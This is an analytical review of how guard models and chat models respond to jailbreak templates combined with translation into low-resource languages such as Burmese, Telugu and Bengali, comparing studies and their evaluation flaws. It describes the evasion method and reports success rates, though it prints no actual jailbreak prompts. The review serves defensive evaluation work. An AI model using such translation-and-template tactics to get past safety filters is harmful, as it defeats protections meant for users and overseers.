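Many detectors miss more harmful prompts when a template surrounds the request, and many miss more in low-resource languages. An attacker can combine the two by translating a whole templated prompt into a language such as Burmese. The combined drop in detection may not equal the sum of the two separate drops, because translation changes both the template and the request.

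A guard that recognises English role-play templates by a few stock phrases may miss a Burmese translation that makes those phrases less distinct. Translation can also obscure the harmful request inside the template, for instance by replacing a blunt word with a vague one. If it garbles both the template and the request, the prompt may no longer contain anything harmful to catch. Adding a template can hardly raise the miss rate of a guard that already misses nearly everything in a language, as WildGuard did in Tamil.

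The attacker can also translate only the payload and leave the template in English. When Deng and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, the language's resource level made little difference.

### What a test has to report

A test needs four groups of harmful prompts, each with matching harmless prompts, to show how the two difficulties combine. The table gives the results of an imaginary detector.

| | English | Low-resource language |
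|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | Flags 90% of harmful, 2% of harmless | Flags 60% of harmful, 2% of harmless |
| Templated prompts | Flags 70% of harmful, 10% of harmless | Flags 60% of harmful, 40% of harmless |

The template lowers recall by 20 points in English, and the language lowers it by 30 points on plain prompts. If the losses added up, recall on templated prompts in the low-resource language would be 40%. The difference from that sum is the interaction:

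$$I = (R_{\text{low, templated}} - R_{\text{low, plain}}) - (R_{\text{English, templated}} - R_{\text{English, plain}})$$

The interaction in recall is (60 − 60) − (70 − 90), or +20 points, so the combination of template and low-resource language looks easier to detect than expected. But the detector also flags 40% of the harmless templated prompts in that language. If $R$ is instead recall minus the false positive rate, the four values are 88, 60, 58 and 20, and the interaction is −10 points, so the combination is harder to detect than expected. A test without harmless templated prompts would not reveal this.

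### The interaction in chat models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested all four combinations on chat models rather than detectors. They sent six models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in ten languages, both plain and inside a published template that its creators had optimised against GPT-4o. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for three of the models.

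| Chat model | English, plain | English, templated | Telugu, plain | Telugu, templated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 38.5% |

The template raised the smaller Llama model's rate by 88.5 points in English but only 10 in Telugu. For the larger Llama model, the increases were almost the same (34 points in English and 32 in Telugu), so the effects of the template and the language added up. For GPT-4o, the template raised the rate three times as much in Telugu as in English, and in Bengali it raised the rate from 8% to 82%. All three patterns appeared again with 520 requests from AdvBench.

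Some of the smaller Llama model's answers in Telugu may have been too garbled to count as unsafe, which would make the template look less effective there. Even so, the same template and language interacted differently in each of the three models, so a developer can't predict their combined effect by testing templates and languages separately. There is little reason to expect the interaction to be more consistent across detectors.

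### SEALGuard and the missing group

Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, came closer to testing the combination on guard models. They collected 29,604 English prompts:

- 18,846 harmless instructions from Alpaca
- 8,959 plain harmful prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails
- 1,799 jailbreaks, which they made by applying nine types of disguise to harmful requests from four other collections

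The disguises include personas, nested stories, computer code and ciphers. Google Translate then produced versions in Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers used 90% of the prompts for testing.

The table shows how three existing guards did. The false positive rates are estimates from the guards' recall and precision.

| Guard | Plain harmful prompts flagged, English | Plain harmful prompts flagged, nine other languages | Jailbreaks flagged, all ten languages | Harmless prompts flagged, all ten languages |
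|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% | about 3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% | about 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | about 45% | about 45% | about 45% | about 46% |

The smallest guard flagged harmless prompts as often as harmful ones, so its verdicts were no better than random guesses. Its stable recall is therefore not evidence of robustness, because it had no ability to tell the two apart that a template or translation could weaken.

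Shan and colleagues report that the larger Llama Guard's recall falls by 18 points, from 58.8% to 41.0%, on multilingual jailbreaks. That comparison changes the language, the disguise and the source of the payloads at once. English jailbreaks also make up a tenth of the multilingual set, and the comparison gives no separate figure for them.

The published figures still imply that the guard's recall on jailbreaks in the other nine languages is between 34% and 46%, whatever its recall on English ones. If it caught about 49% of the English jailbreaks, the combined loss from language and disguise equals the sum of the two separate losses. The combined loss is larger than that sum if the guard caught more of the English jailbreaks, and smaller if it caught fewer. The figures are therefore compatible with an interaction in either direction.

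### What SEALGuard learned

Shan and colleagues also trained their own guard, SEALGuard. They added small matrices to SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter language model for Southeast Asian languages, and trained only those matrices, using 14,800 prompts (5% of the data). SEALGuard caught 97.2% of harmful prompts overall, and more than 95% in each of ten categories of plain harm and nine types of jailbreak. Its precision of 98.9% implies that it flagged about 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Without the extra training, SeaLLM caught only 15% of the harmful prompts.

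This is good evidence that a little training in the right languages helps a lot with familiar kinds of prompt, but much weaker evidence that SEALGuard recognises harm inside a template. The training and test data contain the same nine types of disguise, every disguised prompt is harmful, and the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. SEALGuard may therefore have learned to flag the disguises, and its 0.6% false positive rate doesn't apply to harmless templated prompts.

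Translation may also have made the jailbreaks easier to detect. Some jailbreaks disguise the request with a letter-shifting cipher and others write it in Zulu, and Shan and colleagues don't report checking how Google Translate handled either. If it garbled them consistently, SEALGuard could have learned to recognise the garbled text.

### Comparing a prompt with stored attacks

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tried to detect translated attacks without training a guard. Their codebook is a fixed list of 13,811 harmful English prompts from a public collection of prompt injections and jailbreaks. A multilingual embedding model turns each prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Such models learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, including a text and its translation.

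When a new prompt $x$ arrives in any language, the same model computes its vector $f(x)$. The detector then finds the stored vector $c$ that is most similar:

$$s(x) = \max_{c}\; f(x) \cdot c$$

All the vectors have length 1, so this product is their cosine similarity. The detector flags the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it would flag a Russian prompt with a similarity of 0.78 to one stored attack, even if the other stored attacks were unrelated.

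Alanova and colleagues tested the method on four English datasets and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. None of these is a low-resource language, so the test shows how the method handles translation but not how it handles a language with little text in the embedding model's training data. The table gives recall at thresholds that flag about 1% of harmless prompts, using BGE-M3, their main embedding model.

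| Dataset | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The collection that supplied the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| A second collection of prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

The detector's score fell by at most 13 points when the language changed within any dataset, but by up to 89 when the dataset changed. The method carries over well to other languages when the attacks resemble the stored ones, as in the second collection. But even in English, the detector missed most harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, which contains plain harmful requests, and in Aegis 2.0, which has many kinds of unsafe prompt.

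Alanova and colleagues attribute the good results to standard attack patterns, which they say the first two datasets contain. The first dataset doesn't fit this explanation, because the detector caught only a quarter of its harmful English prompts, even though the codebook came from the same collection. The claim of reliable transfer therefore rests mostly on the second dataset. The paper also gives conflicting AUROC values for that dataset, 0.85 to 0.88 for the translations in one table and 0.98 to 0.99 in another.

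### Harm or known wording?

The codebook seems to detect resemblance to known attacks rather than harm in general, since its recall collapses on plain harmful requests. Alanova and colleagues didn't test harmless templated prompts, but the codebook may flag those too. Most of the words in a long templated prompt belong to the template, so a harmless request in a stored template could have nearly the same vector as a harmful one.

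Adding more attacks to the codebook doesn't solve this. A new entry can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a larger codebook flags at least as many harmful and harmless prompts. On the first dataset, a quarter of the codebook caught 77% of the harmful prompts that Google had translated into Russian and flagged 33% of the harmless ones. The full codebook caught 91% and flagged 55%.

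This trade-off also affects the paper's largest claim, that the filter reduced successful attacks on three chat models by 96% on the first dataset. In one of those tests, the results imply that only 8 of 500 harmful Russian prompts got past the filter, a recall of 98%. At a 1% false positive rate, recall on the same kind of prompts was 22%. Elsewhere in the paper, a threshold that caught 82% of these prompts also flagged 44% of harmless ones, so the filter in the attack test, which caught more, probably blocked at least 44% of harmless prompts.

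A codebook could still be a low-compute first check for attacks that people copy and translate. A developer would need to set the threshold separately for each language, since translation lowers the similarity. On the first dataset, the threshold for a false positive rate of about 1% was 0.79 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in the other languages.

### A detector that reads only the text

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce MLJailDe, a small classifier for templated prompts in low-resource languages. It reads only the prompt, because they argue against relying on the internal numbers or outputs of the model it protects. A change of language can change those internal numbers, so a rule learned in English may fail in Bengali. A detector built around one model also may not work with another.

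They took 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts in English from JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset that tracks how jailbreaks change, and kept 60 of the 600 for testing. For training, they proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model translates each of the other 540 prompts into Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. It writes three versions in each language and translates each one back into English.
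2. The researchers discard versions whose meaning has changed. They also discard translated jailbreaks that no longer get a harmful answer from a chat model. This leaves 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts, including the English ones.
3. They train the classifier to predict the label and, at the same time, to give prompts with the same label similar vectors in every language.

For a prompt $i$ and another prompt $p$ with the same label, the second part of the training reduces the loss

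$$\ell_{ip} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/0.1}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_{ij}/0.1}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two prompts' vectors. Suppose a Bengali jailbreak is being compared with just one English jailbreak and one harmless Bengali prompt. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is about 2.13, so training moves the two jailbreaks together and the harmless prompt away.

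Google Translate translated the English test prompts into the ten languages, and people checked the translations. Including the English originals, the test set had 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged (of 330) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 330) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 94 | 5 |
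| Prompt Guard 2 | 174 | 9 |
| JBShield | 190 | 230 |
| GPT-5 | 329 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 56 |
| MLJailDe, trained on English only | 35 | 1 |
| MLJailDe, trained on unfiltered translations | 325 | 17 |
| MLJailDe | 321 | 1 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only a short instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe, missed almost none of the jailbreaks but raised more false alarms than MLJailDe. Low-resource languages evidently don't stop strong general models from recognising these jailbreaks.

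### How far the result supports the argument

JBShield, which reads a model's hidden states, flagged more harmless prompts than jailbreaks. That looks more like a badly placed threshold or a set-up problem than a missing signal, so the poor result may not count against reading hidden states. Jiang and colleagues didn't test OmniGuard, the multilingual detector that also reads them.

Detectors that read only the text also depend on language. With English training alone, MLJailDe caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks. If it caught most of the 30 in English, it caught almost none of the 300 in other languages. Adding translated training data greatly improved detection. Aziz and colleagues' detector, which reads hidden states, often needed only a few examples in a new language, but that result is for plain requests without a jailbreak template. The practical argument for text classifiers is stronger,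 because they work with any chat model, including closed ones.

The test set also has only 60 different prompts among its 660. Filtering the translations appears to prevent 16 false alarms, but two harmless prompts wrongly flagged in most languages could account for all of them. Jiang and colleagues also measured performance on the test set after each round of training and for each setting of the loss, and the F1 of 98.5% they reported was the highest result. F1 averaged 97.3% over five runs, which shows that the training is fairly stable but not that the classifier would do as well on other prompts.

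In another experiment, each language was left out of training in turn. F1 on the omitted language averaged 97.1%. Burmese was the hardest: the detector caught 25 of 30 jailbreaks and flagged 2 of 30 harmless prompts. These results are encouraging for languages without training data, but the test prompts came from the same English dataset as the training prompts.

MLJailDe may recognise templates rather than harm. It reads at most 512 tokens, while the prompts in Jiang and colleagues' speed test averaged 1,526. If it cuts off longer prompts, it often processes only the beginning, which in many jailbreaks is the template. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts use templates, and they didn't test the harmful requests on their own, so it's unclear from their results whether the template made detection in Burmese harder or easier.

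### The African Trust and Safety benchmark

All these tests translate English attacks, but speakers of a language may write quite different ones. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* collects attacks from an open competition. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, ran the competition with Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, of which 4,216 are in the final benchmark.

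The organisers published the tests on 29 July 2026, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The eight languages in that title are only the most common ones, making up 95% of the tests. Swahili accounts for 33.4%, Hausa for 21.6% and Yoruba for 14.1%, followed by Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. In *Final Scores Are Live*, the Zindi organiser meganomaly (2026) counts 18 African languages, as well as prompts that mix languages.

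Many of the attacks use familiar kinds of template. Role-play accounts for 12.9% of the tests, hypothetical scenarios for 9.7%, and taking over the model's persona for 7.0%. Another 6.5% use translation as part of the attack.

The organisers first removed near-duplicate attacks, including prompts that reused a template with small changes. Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 then scored each attack on its validity, the evidence that it worked and its cultural relevance, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Finally, the organisers kept only attacks that reliably produced harmful behaviour in the target model. According to Zindi, the targets were language models trained or deployed in Africa.

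This process favours attacks that work, but the judges may misread some of the languages, so the surviving prompts in Akan, for example, may be relatively easy for a language model to understand. Removing near-duplicates prevents one popular template from dominating the scores but also removes the closest comparisons between different payloads in the same template.

Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) asked for the prompt, the model's response and a description of the attack for each submission. The organisers don't mention plain versions of the requests or harmless templated prompts. A guard's score on the benchmark would therefore measure only its recall on successful attacks.

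The organisers haven't published scores for individual chat models, and nobody appears to have published results for a detector. Even a detector's recall would be imprecise for some combinations of language and template, because they have few tests. Akan, for example, has about 135 tests, and only about 17 of them use role-play if it is as common there as in the whole benchmark.
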